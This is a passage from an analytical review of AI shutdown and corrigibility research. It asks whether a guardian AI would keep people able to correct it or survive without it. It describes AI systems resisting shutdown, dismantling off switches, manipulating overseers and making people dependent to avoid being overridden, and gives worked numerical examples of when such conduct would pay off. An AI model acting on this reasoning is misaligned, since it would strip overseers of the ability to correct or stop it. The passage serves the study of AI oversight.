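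One option could come to dominate because random pushes tend to cancel out, while small pushes in the same direction add up. But the AI pushed because it was programmed to, not because it had discovered that narrowing the person's choices would help it. The simulation therefore shows how agency might shrink as a by-product, but gives no evidence that an AI would try to reduce it.

The person in the simulation also may not have lost anything. All four options still existed, and the person had come to prefer one. Someone who falls in love with the cello may give up tennis and chess without being any less free. The change would be more worrying if the person could no longer go back, as when a country's people forget how to run its hospitals, but the simulation doesn't include forgetting.

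Another reply is that an AI that understood people would know that they want to remain capable. Mitelut and colleagues expect this reply, and answer that human agency must be a separate goal because the AI may change what people want. Their answer is good if the AI follows people's current approval, but less convincing if it follows what they would want with full information and without its influence. Finding out what they would want under those conditions would be hard.

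Their formula for protecting agency needs more work. It adds up the value of each goal a person could pursue, after multiplying any goal that has lost value by a penalty factor. The penalty is meant to stop a large gain in one goal from justifying the complete loss of another. Suppose that comfort and running your own affairs are each worth 5, and the AI raises the first to 12 and reduces the second to 0. Zero times any penalty is still zero, so the total rises from 10 to 12 and the change looks like an improvement. Subtracting a penalty based on the size of the loss would fix this.

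They also want AI systems to take over more and more of the job of judging whether an action preserves human agency. This would be risky with a guardian, because people who couldn't tell that they were losing control couldn't check its claim that they weren't.

### A kind master

In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people would be unfree under a superintelligence however well it treated them. He relies on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom as non-domination. On this theory, you are dominated if someone has the power to interfere in your choices without having to take account of your interests as you see them, even if they never use that power. A dog whose kind owner lets it run all over the house is still dominated, because the owner could stop it at any time.

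Sparrow argues that people would not be free under a friendly AI even if it interfered only for their good, just as they are not free under a benevolent dictator. In his view, power is compatible with freedom only if the people under it can challenge its decisions and ultimately resist them. Russell suggests that an AI could carry out people's wishes and let them decide what is good for them. Sparrow replies that if the AI were clever enough to defeat any attempt to limit its power, it would follow their wishes only because it chose to.

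Sparrow's argument concerns power, so teaching people skills wouldn't be enough to answer it. A nation of skilled engineers would still be unfree under a guardian that could overrule them or withdraw their training whenever it liked. The argument is weaker against a guardian that people can still switch off. But if people came to depend on the guardian so heavily that switching it off would cause them serious harm, they would have little power to resist it, even if the guardian itself hadn't changed. A guardian that wanted to avoid being a master would therefore have to keep people able to refuse it, and so give up the protection from being switched off that their dependence offers.

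Sparrow's position is weakest if the guardian is certain to remain friendly. He says we would still be unfree because it could harm us if it wanted to. But if it could never want to, it is unclear why this should matter, and he admits that the case stretches our ideas about freedom to their limits. He would be satisfied with a design that made it impossible for the AI to want to act against our interests, so much of the remaining disagreement is about engineering. He doubts anyone could build such an AI, and he worries that it would lock in a mistaken idea of what our interests are.

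Other things also matter in life besides freedom from domination. If supporters of a Guardian AI are right that humanity will destroy itself without one, people who refuse a guardian will be free only until then. Sparrow concludes that we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. Stopping it would avoid the choice if every country agreed. He allows that we might sometimes be right to become an AI's pets, but says we should see this prospect as a "threat rather than promise".

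### Choosing to rely on it

People may have good reasons to rely on a guardian. It is reasonable for a diabetic who can't make insulin to buy it from a company, and not having to study chemistry leaves her more time for things she enjoys. Mitelut and colleagues agree that people reasonably give up some liberties in order to live together safely. They ask who would have the right to make that decision for everyone, and whether handing over nearly all control could ever be safe.

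When people leave a guardian switched on, trust and capture can look identical from the outside. Clark offers a useful test of whether they have really chosen. They trust the guardian if they have an accurate view of it and could still stop it, but decide not to. If they leave it on because it has distorted their information or taken away their alternatives, it has captured them.

The first generation might choose to depend on a guardian knowing exactly what they were giving up, but their great-grandchildren would inherit that dependence and might not know enough to judge whether it was still a good idea. A vote every ten years on whether to keep the guardian would mean little if nobody could assess its record or keep the hospitals open without it. A guardian that respected people's choice to rely on it would therefore have to keep them capable of choosing again.

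This wouldn't require everyone to learn engineering. The guardian could pay volunteers generously to become engineers, doctors and auditors, and everyone else could do what they liked. But if fewer people could judge and replace the guardian, manipulating them would do less total harm to human welfare, so a guardian that cared about welfare would have less reason to avoid it.

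## Would a guardian want people who could survive its failure or correct its errors?

Even a guardian that wants only for humanity to survive has a reason to keep people capable. It might break down, leaving people to manage alone, or it might keep running but make a mistake that people could catch.

### People as a backup

Suppose a guardian wants only to maximize humanity's chance of surviving the next century. It can keep people able to live without it, or it can let them become dependent. Humanity is safe while the guardian works, but the guardian will fail with probability *f*. If it fails, people who can live without it would survive with probability *s*₁, and dependent people with probability *s*₀.

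Capable people also create risks. They have a chance *w* of mistakenly removing a guardian that was working well, and they would then have to survive without it. They might also build something dangerous, such as a new virus, which adds *m* to the risk of extinction.

The risk of extinction is therefore about *f*(1 − *s*₀) if people are dependent, and about *f*(1 − *s*₁) + *w*(1 − *s*₁) + *m* if they are capable. Capacity makes survival more likely if

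*f*(*s*₁ − *s*₀) > *w*(1 − *s*₁) + *m*

The left side is the benefit of having capable people when the guardian fails, and the right side is the harm they might do while it is working. The first term on the right, *w*(1 − *s*₁), is the override discount for a guardian that cares only about survival.

The table uses invented numbers, with *s*₁ at 0.8, *s*₀ at 0.2 and *w* at 0.02 throughout.

| | Benefit of capacity | Cost of capacity | Extinction risk if people are dependent | Extinction risk if people are capable |
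|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0.05, *m* = 0 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 4% | 1.4% |
| *f* = 0.001, *m* = 0 | 0.0006 | 0.004 | 0.08% | 0.42% |
| *f* = 0.05, *m* = 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.034 | 4% | 4.4% |

A guardian with a 5 per cent chance of failing should want capable people, unless they add at least about 2.6 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If they add no risk, the break-even value of *f*, the guardian's chance of failing, is about 0.7 per cent. A guardian that thought its own chance of failing was lower than that would prefer people to be dependent.

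Now suppose the guardian has a 5 per cent chance of failing but believes the chance is 0.1 per cent. It would expect dependence to cut the risk of extinction from 0.42 to 0.08 per cent, but dependence would actually raise it from 1.4 to 4 per cent. Of two guardians with the same goal and the same faults, only the overconfident one would prefer dependence. A low opinion of people would have a similar effect, because the guardian would overestimate *w* and *m* or underestimate *s*₁.

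A guardian that had only a 0.1 per cent chance of failing would be right, given its goal, to prefer that people depend on it. But neither the guardian nor anyone else could easily confirm that the chance was that low, because even a guardian with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year would have about a 60 per cent chance of running for fifty years without a failure.

The inequality is only bookkeeping, and it simplifies in several ways:

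- It counts only survival. A failure that killed half of humanity would make no difference to this guardian if the other half recovered.
- It assumes that dependent people never remove the guardian by mistake. With these numbers, dependent people are four times as likely as capable people to die out afterwards. If they made the mistake even a quarter as often, they would run the same risk from it.
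- It treats a breakdown and a deliberate removal as equally dangerous. People could prepare for a removal, so it might be safer. If a hostile AI had destroyed the guardian, on the other hand, human skills might hardly help.
- It leaves out other backups. A second machine that could take over would make human skills less important, unless the same fault could stop both machines.
- It leaves out cases in which people are right to remove the guardian.

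The backup argument also supports only self-sufficiency, not override capacity. A guardian could store seeds and train engineers while hiding its evidence and locking its off switch, which would keep *s*₁ high but lower *w*. A case for override capacity has to start from the possibility that the guardian is working as designed and still wrong.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the best-known formal case for leaving people able to stop a machine. In the game, a machine can take an action without asking, propose it to a human and wait for her answer, or switch itself off. If it asks, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off. The machine's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain how good the action would be for her. The human knows, but she can't write down everything she wants.

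For example, a guardian might consider adding a vaccine to the world's drinking water. It might think there is a 70 per cent chance that people would be glad, making the plan worth 10 points, and a 30 per cent chance that they would feel violated, making it worth −20.

| The guardian's choice | If people would be glad (70%) | If people would feel violated (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 10 | −20 | 1 |
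| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask someone who is never wrong | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a faultless human is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the machine believes about the action. Asking is strictly better if the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. The human switches the machine off only when the action is bad for her, so stopping then serves the machine's objective better than continuing.

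This reasoning holds only if the human's answer depends on whether the action is good. If the machine treated a shutdown as a random event, like a lightning strike, it would never do better by waiting to see whether a shutdown happened.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the guardian's overseers give the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. Asking them is then worth

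0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*

Acting without asking is worth 1, so asking stops paying when *e* reaches about 0.46. This guardian should therefore consult even quite poor judges.

The limit on people's error rate can be much stricter. For a guardian that would otherwise act, the break-even rate is the expected loss from acting divided by the sum of the expected gain and the expected loss. In the vaccine example, this is 6/(7 + 6), or about 46 per cent. If the guardian were 99 per cent sure that people would be glad, the limit would fall to about 2 per cent. But if the unlikely bad outcome were worth −900 instead of −20, the limit would rise to about 48 per cent. A guardian that is nearly always right can still gain from asking fallible people, provided its rare mistakes would be catastrophic.

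Some people judge too poorly to be worth asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler couldn't tell whether it was driving badly. After generations of depending on a guardian, adults might also have forgotten so much that their error rate was above the limit. Even a guardian that wanted only what was best for them would then have a reason to stop asking.

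### The value of better-informed overseers

The off-switch game treats the human's competence as fixed, but a guardian could improve it. If training cut the overseers' error rate from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, asking them about the vaccine would be worth 6.35 points instead of 4.4. A guardian that expected thousands of such decisions would have a reason to publish its evidence and pay for independent scientists.

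Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a machine whose beliefs about the value of an action follow a bell curve:

Δ = *σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *k*

- Δ is the gain from asking, compared with the best alternative.
- *σ*² is the variance of the machine's beliefs, which measures how unsure it is.
- *r* is how sharply the human's chance of approving rises, on average, as the action gets better for her.
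- *μ* is the machine's best estimate of the action's value, and |*μ*| is its size, ignoring any minus sign.
- *k* is the chance that the human will overrule the machine's best guess.

(*r* and *k* replace longer expressions in the original.) The first term is what the machine gains because the human's answers are related to the action's value. The second is what it would lose by asking if they were unrelated. Better-informed overseers would tend to have a higher *r*, but the formula multiplies *r* by the machine's uncertainty, so a guardian with no uncertainty would gain nothing from a higher *r*.

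In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues drop the bell curve and allow any beliefs and any pattern of human error. They find that the best choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the human's chance of answering correctly in each case. (Their main formula has the wrong probability in one term as printed, but the proof has the right one.)

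Approval is worth little from overseers who would also approve a bad plan. If the vaccine plan goes to overseers who wrongly reject 40 per cent of good plans but never approve a bad one, asking them is worth 4.2 points. Asking overseers who approve everything is worth only 1 point, the same as not asking, even though they never reject a good plan.

Wängberg and colleagues get their result by representing a fallible human as a rational one who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises this kind of reformulation as artificial. The arithmetic above doesn't depend on the reformulation, since it uses only the chance that the overseers are wrong.

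Dependence could lead even excellent judges to approve everything. In the game, stopping the machine only prevents the action it was about to take. Suppose instead that the only way to stop the vaccine plan is to switch off the whole guardian. If self-sufficient people lose 2 points by switching it off, they will stop a plan worth −20, and asking them is worth 6.4 points. If dependent people lose 30 points, they will allow the plan, because −20 is better than −30. Asking them is then worth 1 point, even though they understand the plan perfectly.

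In Clark's argument, the guardian gains from people's reluctance to use the switch. Here this guardian loses 5.4 points from the same reluctance, because it wants to know when it is wrong. It would therefore want people to be both well informed and self-sufficient, or at least to have a way to reject one plan without shutting everything down.

### When uncertainty is not enough

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise this as an important limitation. A machine with other sources might disable its switch, learn what she wants and then decide for itself. A guardian could study people's conversations and purchases, and the more it learned about their wishes this way, the less it would need competent overseers.

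Designers can't solve this by making the guardian as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a machine is ineffective if it has too little confidence in its own judgement and hard to correct if it has too much. In their simulations, the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to a human and an AI that each see only part of the situation. A guardian would probably be in this position, because it might know about an outbreak its overseers hadn't heard of. If they rejected the vaccine, it might reasonably be unsure whether they disliked the plan or just didn't know the facts. It could then show them the evidence or overrule them.

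A guardian might also misunderstand what people care about. According to *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), a robot with a perfect model of human preferences can always do better than one that obeys every order, but a robot whose model leaves out some of what people value obeys less than it should. For example, a guardian that didn't know people wanted to run their own lives might mistake their objections to the vaccine for ignorance about medicine.

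Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which this kind of error makes a machine impossible to correct. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to learn what a human wants. The machine in the example chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where there should be a minus. A machine with this error values the −50 outcome at 54.

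The faulty machine is still unsure what the human wants, but it rates the risky action as better either way, since both 2 and 54 are more than 1. Nothing the human tells it can change its decision, and it ignores an order to shut down. The disaster happens in 5 per cent of games and lowers the average result by 2.5 points. Since nobody can win more than 2 points, the human loses on average whatever she does.

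If the programmers also hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order, the human can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it disobeys. She then gains 0.9 points on average. But if the machine can find a way around the switch, the faulty version will do so, and she again loses points on average. Carey argues that designers need a small, simple shutdown module that they can check separately and that the machine has no reason to remove.

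A guardian with a fault like this would also see no point in educating its overseers, since their advice couldn't change its decisions. It would therefore lose its incentive to keep people capable just when they most needed to stop it. People would need to have kept their skills for some other reason, and a shutdown module would help them only if they could tell when to use it.

### Listening without deferring

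*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025, accepted by *Philosophical Studies*) argues that even a machine without such a fault might not defer, partly because it might not value learning. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse, on average, for an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. But an agent may sometimes avoid free information if it gives extra weight to the worst case, because the information might be misleading, or if it suspects it might update its beliefs wrongly. This could plausibly happen with a guardian, since its designers might want it to have both caution and self-doubt.

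Neth's second reason is that people's answers may not show what they want. He imagines an AI assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking it without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer has more than about a 1.2 per cent chance of being wrong, Rob does better by not asking.

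This limit is much lower than the 46 per cent in the vaccine example because Rob risks less. It is 90 per cent sure that Alice would like the hotel, and if she wouldn't, the average loss is only 5 points. Training overseers might bring their error rate below such a limit, but it wouldn't help much if people lied or deceived themselves about what they wanted.

Rob wouldn't object to hearing Alice's answer as long as it didn't have to obey. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it would listen to her and then book the hotel whatever she said. Neth concludes that an AI can value information without deferring to people.

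The same distinction weakens the argument that a guardian would want people to be able to override it. A guardian that wanted information might educate people to give it better advice but still make every final decision itself. People would then keep the skills to judge the guardian but have no power to stop it.

Neth also points out that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If people's answers can mislead, whether the machine defers depends on its initial beliefs about their preferences, and those beliefs may be just as hard to get right. He accepts that a machine might defer most of the time, but he thinks there is a substantial probability that real AI agents would sometimes fail to defer, because people so often give misleading signals about what they want.

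### Agents that expect nothing from correction

Clark accepts the off-switch result but argues that it doesn't apply to a settled agent. People can help correct a guardian in two ways. They can give it information, for instance by showing that it has misunderstood its goal, or they can catch its errors, which helps even if the guardian learns nothing. Clark describes an agent that is certain it makes mistakes at a fixed rate and that its overseers catch some of them. This agent has good reason to want oversight even though it has no doubt about its goal and nothing to learn.

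A settled agent expects neither benefit. It sees an override as something that stops its work for reasons unrelated to whether the work is good, much as the machine in the off-switch game would see a lightning strike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly find that a machine that is certain what the human wants has no reason to let her decide if she might make a mistake.

Clark's formula for manipulating overseers shows how much corrective value would be enough to change the guardian's decision. Once the guardian counts the corrections it would lose, the manipulation stops being worthwhile if

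*N* ≤ *μρ* + *F*

As before, *N* is the guardian's net gain from manipulating its overseers, and *μρ* is the harm to the overseers. *F* is the value of the lost corrections. In the earlier example, *N* was 1.56 points out of 100 and *μρ* was almost zero, so *F* would have to be about 1.56 points.

That attempt recovered four of the six points in the override discount. Clark assumes that the guardian loses the same share, two-thirds, of its overseers' corrections. The guardian would therefore leave its overseers alone if it thought all their corrections together were worth about 2.3 points. This protection doesn't depend on the number of overseers, because although harm to 20,000 people barely changes a total for eight billion, a single overseer who stopped a disastrous plan could save all eight billion.

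A settled agent sets *F* at zero. If its overseers would in fact have caught serious errors, manipulating them could harm the goal it was trying to protect. Clark calls this a failure of overconfidence, because the guardian could make it even if its designers had specified its goal perfectly.

*F* would probably shrink as the guardian made fewer errors for people to catch. A guardian might therefore want well-informed overseers for its first fifty years and lose interest in them later. It might even plan to learn what it could from people and then make it harder for them to intervene.

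Clark conjectures that AI systems will be settled by default. He argues that a system doubts its own goal only if its designers build in that doubt. A system might know that people wrote its goal, perhaps badly, and still pursue the goal as written. To take their mistakes into account, it would need the goal of doing what they meant. But Clark concedes that his argument covers only doubts about the goal. Developers often have people point out an AI system's errors during training, which might teach the system to expect useful correction.

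Even a guardian that was certain of its own judgement could want people to be self-sufficient, because a solar storm could destroy its data centres. It would have a reason to make sure people could feed and heat themselves without it, but no reason to let them question its decisions while it was running.

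## Would a guardian designed to accept correction keep people able to correct it?

A guardian that is certain of its judgement has no reason to let people question it. Its designers could make it corrigible, meaning that it would accept correction whether or not it had doubts. Most formal work on corrigibility concerns only the command to shut down.

Designing a guardian to obey that order every time would not by itself keep people able to tell when to give it or to cope with the result.

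### Four requirements

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote four requirements from *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper by Nate Soares and colleagues that much later work builds on. A corrigible system must:

1. tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off
2. not try to manipulate or deceive them
3. repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least report the fault
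4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or builds new systems.

People can become dependent on a guardian that neither resists nor deceives them, so the first two requirements don't rule dependence out. The third might, if trained operators count as a safety measure. The fourth comes closest to ruling it out, but its effect depends on what "ability" means. A passenger in a moving car is able to open the door, but she would be badly hurt if she jumped out. Programmers in a dependent country are able to shut the guardian down in the same sense. If that is all "ability" means, the guardian could meet all four requirements while the last course for grid engineers lapsed. If ability includes being able to bear the consequences, the fourth requirement forbids the guardian from letting that happen.

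The requirements also mention only programmers. A guardian could keep a few hundred of them well informed while everyone else forgot how to check its work.

### Compensating the guardian for a shutdown

One simple design for a shutdown button gives the guardian two goals, to protect humanity until someone presses the button and to stop as quickly as possible afterwards. The forum post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains why this fails. The guardian can foresee that a press would make it abandon the goal of protecting humanity, so while it still has that goal, it has a reason to prevent the press.

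Utility indifference, an idea that dates from 2010, tries to remove that reason by compensating the guardian for a shutdown. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate how well the guardian would do at its protective goal if nobody pressed the button. Call this 100 points.
2. Estimate how well it would do at its shutdown goal if somebody did. Call this 5 points.
3. Add the difference, 95 points, to its score whenever somebody presses the button.

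The guardian now expects 100 points whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gains nothing by preventing a press or causing one. The compensation adjusts to whatever the guardian does beforehand, so the two scores always match. As a result, the guardian plans as if nobody would ever press the button.

This is also why the guardian has no reason to maintain the switch. Suppose testing the wiring and training the officials who might use it would lower the mission's score by 1 point. The guardian would then score 99 if nobody pressed the button. The compensation would fall to 94, so a press would also be worth 99. The guardian would therefore lose a point in both cases. If it could gain a tenth of a point by using the wiring elsewhere, it would take the switch apart. Carey and Everitt note that an indifferent agent also has no particular reason to make sure people give it the right instructions,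 or to avoid building other systems that ignore the button.

For the same reason, an indifferent guardian would not seek dependence as protection. In Clark's terms, the compensation reduces the loss from an intervention to zero, so there is no override discount to recover. But people's reaction would also no longer deter it. In the earlier example where dependence made the mission two points easier, a guardian with a 5 per cent chance of provoking people only broke even. An indifferent guardian in the same position would gain about 0.9 points, because the easier mission would add 1.4 on average and the attempt would use up half a point. If people shut it down in response, it would expect full compensation. Utility indifference therefore doesn't prevent the guardian from fostering dependence, and it removes one possible deterrent.

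Under a later version, causal indifference, the guardian tries to do well in two imagined worlds, one in which somebody presses the button and one in which nobody does. Both worlds count however unlikely a press really is, so the guardian has to prepare for a press. It would keep the wiring intact and avoid building systems that don't respond to the button. But it must ignore its own influence over whether anyone presses the button, so it would have no reason to keep the officials properly informed.

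Whether a causally indifferent guardian would keep people self-sufficient depends on how its designers define a successful shutdown. If the guardian only has to stop, it can leave the hospitals to fail. If the hospitals must also keep running, it has to make sure that people can run them. Carey and Everitt favour something like the second definition. They point out that abruptly switching off a system in charge of an electricity network could be dangerous, and they think a system should ideally hand control back responsibly.

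### What Thornley's theorems show

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks what kind of agent would leave a shutdown button alone and still do useful work. The agent can do nothing, which leaves some chance, say 10 per cent, that somebody will press the button. It can also act to lower that chance, say to 3 per cent, or raise it by trying to press the button itself.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six assumptions that Thornley makes about the agent:

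- Its preference between two options doesn't change when other options become available.
- If it likes one option at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
- It prefers a higher chance of getting something it likes more.
- It doesn't mind if some of the probability moves from one outcome to another that it likes equally well.
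- It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.
- It cares about the results of interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects if nobody presses the button to what it expects if somebody does will reliably try to prevent a press. An agent with the opposite preference will try to press the button itself. The theorem allows an agent to do neither only if it has no preference between the two outcomes. Thornley proves three theorems in all, and concludes that agents of this kind will often interfere with the button even when they must give up something they value to do so. Thornley adds that more patient agents will give up more, so the problem is worse for a far-sighted guardian.

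The theorem doesn't show that a guardian that cared about people would choose dependence over doing nothing. The interference in Thornley's model changes only the odds of a shutdown, while dependence also makes a shutdown more harmful.

Designers could try to break the sixth assumption by training the guardian to dislike interfering with its button. Thornley argues that this would be difficult. Even if it worked, the guardian might still be willing to close an engineering school, which could leave fewer people able to correct it.

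Thorstad objects that the theorem ignores what happens when people ask an AI to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI could likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once people asked it to. The request would be evidence that something was badly wrong, and disobeying it would be bad in itself for an AI that cared about people's wishes.

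This is a good reason to expect a reasonably well-aligned guardian to obey a correction, but it does less to show that anyone would give one. Dependence makes people less willing to correct the guardian or less able to tell when they should, so even an obedient guardian can go uncorrected.

Thorstad also describes a way to escape the theorem. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), building on Thornley's work, train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent will try to do well in a two-day run and in a fifty-year run, but it has no preference between the two lengths. Clark accepts that his argument does not cover agents with such gaps in their preferences, because it assumes the agent can place all outcomes on a single scale.

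Cullen and colleagues test the idea in small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. They reward it for varying the length of its games, and measure its neutrality by

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*)

where Pr(*l*) is the chance that the game has length *l*. With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, and about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90 per cent of the time. The trained agents came close to the best possible scores both for neutrality and for collecting coins within whatever length they had chosen.

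Thorstad argues that this neutrality makes an agent give up large benefits. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game offers 100. An ordinary agent would always choose the long game, but a neutral agent would choose it only half the time and average 50.5 coins. A guardian with this design might decide at random whether to protect people for another week or another century. The design would be worth this loss only if guardians were otherwise likely to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the argument that they would be is incomplete.

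A neutral guardian would not want dependence as protection from shutdown. It could still want dependence for other reasons, because it would prefer the fifty-year history in which its mission went best. If it took resources to train engineers and nothing in the guardian's goal rewarded their skill, it would prefer a history in which they went untrained.

### A loophole for indispensable machines

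Carey and Everitt deal with dependence explicitly. In their model, an AI acts, a human decides whether to request a shutdown, the AI responds, and the result has some value *U* for the human. They call the AI "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: the AI always shuts down if the human requests it.
- Vigilance: the human requests a shutdown whenever, given what she can see, stopping the AI has a higher expected value than letting it continue. The AI has to make sure that this is true of her.
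- Caution: the expected value of *U* if the AI shuts down is at least 0.

They add the third condition because an AI could satisfy the first two and still avoid shutdown by "making itself indispensable to the human". The table uses invented values for *U* to show how this could happen. A value of zero means people live as well as they would have if nobody had built the guardian.

| | Self-sufficient country | Dependent country |
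|---|---|---|
| A working guardian stays on | 50 | 60 |
| A faulty guardian stays on | −30 | −30 |
| People shut the guardian down | 5 | −40 |
| Would a vigilant official stop a faulty guardian? | Yes | No |
| Does the guardian meet the caution condition? | Yes | No |

The official in the dependent country is perfectly vigilant. She knows that the guardian is faulty, and it would obey her at once if she told it to shut down. She leaves it on because the result is −30, while a shutdown would result in −40. The caution condition forbids this kind of dependence, because it requires the guardian to leave people no worse off after a shutdown than the zero point.

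Much therefore depends on what level of value designers choose as zero, which Carey and Everitt leave open. If zero meant bare survival, a guardian could leave people cold and hungry after a shutdown and still meet the condition, but if it meant life with a working guardian, hardly any useful guardian could meet it. And if proponents of a Guardian AI are right that humanity would soon destroy itself without one, no guardian could meet the condition unless designers set zero low enough to allow for that.

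Vigilance is also a weaker condition than it sounds, because it only requires people to choose well given the information they have. Suppose guardians in the self-sufficient country have a 5 per cent chance of being faulty, and officials have no evidence either way. Leaving the guardian on is worth 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 30 = 46 on average, far more than the 5 points from a shutdown, so officials who never press the button are vigilant by definition. If they could recognise a fault, they would stop the faulty guardian and average 47.75. But the condition doesn't require the guardian to give them the evidence or training they would need to recognise one.

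Carey and Everitt compare their standard with two others. An AI is "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone tells it to. In their example, a chatbot manipulates a user's decision about whether to stop talking, then does the opposite of what the user says. It still gets the right result because it has worked out what the user really values. A guardian that worked this way could be shutdown aligned even if the people it protected understood nothing.

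The other standard, non-obstruction, requires that if people's wishes changed, they would still do at least as well as they would under a shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI meets this standard, for every change that leaves people vigilant, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance; it doesn't have to be cautious. Dependence makes a shutdown worse, which makes the standard easier to meet, so a guardian could satisfy non-obstruction by becoming indispensable.

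Carey and Everitt also propose a method that meets all three of their conditions whenever that is possible. The AI pursues whatever goal it has, but only in ways that satisfy obedience, vigilance and caution. But checking vigilance and caution requires knowing what people truly value, and designers who knew that could simply tell the AI to pursue it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as rewarding AI systems for keeping their effects small or reversible. A rule like that might discourage a guardian from closing a country's last engineering school, since the country couldn't quickly reopen it after the teachers had died.

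### Corrigibility as help, and as the only goal

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a broader kind of corrigibility in a 2017 essay. He wanted an AI that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed about what it was doing, and remain in effective control of his resources. An official who can't switch off a guardian without causing serious harm has little effective control, so a guardian that fit this description would have to avoid making people that dependent on it.

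Christiano's guardian would keep people able to correct it because its overseers wanted to stay in control. If they came to prefer convenience, it might follow that preference and let them become dependent. An overseer who postponed training each year might lose her ability to correct the guardian without ever choosing to give it up.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), by Ram Potham and Max Harms, proposes an AI whose overriding goal is to keep certain people, its "principals", able to guide, correct and control it. It would protect humanity only because its principals told it to. This design is meant to leave the AI with no separate goal of protecting people that could conflict with accepting correction.

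With this goal, the guardian would probably have to avoid becoming too dangerous to switch off. If its principals couldn't stop it without killing millions of people, it would be failing at its only purpose. It would therefore have a reason to keep hospitals able to run without it, to explain its decisions, and to warn its principals if they were losing the skills to judge those decisions. This holds only if designers define control to include whether people can exercise it without disastrous harm. A guardian that measured control by how reliably it obeyed could still let people become helpless.

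The goal also protects only the principals. If they were the directors of a company, they might order the guardian to make the public depend on it, and the guardian would obey as long as the directors themselves kept control. If the directors were indifferent to the harm a shutdown did to everyone else, they might be willing to stop the guardian even when the public couldn't manage without it.

### Counting the goals people can reach

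In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) give an AI the goal of increasing what people can achieve, and expect corrigibility to mostly follow from this. The AI considers a wide range of goals people might have and estimates how well they could reach each one, without trying to find out which goals they actually have.

For a person *h* and a goal *g*, the capability to attain the goal in state *s* is

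*C*(*s*) = 1 if the goal is already met

*C*(*s*) = *γ* × the average of *C*(*s′*) over the possible next states *s′*, if it isn't

Here *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes later success count for less. *C* is 0 if everything has come to an end with the goal unmet. It is therefore roughly the probability that the person will reach the goal, with a discount for delay. Her individual power is

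*I*(*s*) = log₂ Σ *C*(*s*)^*ζ*

where the sum runs over all her possible goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting *ζ* to 2, so that a goal she has an even chance of reaching counts for a quarter as much as a certain one. If she can choose among *k* goals and be sure of reaching whichever she chooses, her power is log₂ *k* bits.

The average in the formula for *C* depends on what the AI will do, so the AI's help counts as part of the person's power. Suppose a woman can reach eight goals with the AI's help but only two alone. Ignoring delays, she scores log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the same as if she could reach all eight alone. Without the AI she would score only log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so the other two bits depend on the AI.

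Now suppose the AI could teach her to manage without it, but she would then no longer have time for one of her goals.

| | She stays dependent | She learns to manage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Goals she can reach with the AI's help | 8 | 7 |
| Goals she can reach alone | 2 | 6 |
| Power while the AI works | 3 bits | 2.81 bits |
| Power if the AI fails | 1 bit | 2.58 bits |

In the basic model the AI never fails, so the bottom row doesn't count and the AI prefers her to stay dependent, even though its whole purpose is to empower her. Heitzig and Potham expect such an AI to teach people useful skills, but they describe this as an intuition, and here the formula gives the opposite result.

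They acknowledge this problem and, in an appendix, suggest that the designers make the AI assume a small chance that it will stop working, temporarily or permanently, or become corrupted and start acting against human power. The AI would then have to plan for its own failure even if it was overconfident and thought it would never fail.

The size of the assumed chance matters. For a single person, with the simplest settings, the AI tries to minimise the average of 2^−*I*, which in this example is 1 divided by the number of goals she can reach. If the AI is out of action for a share *f* of the time, teaching her is better when

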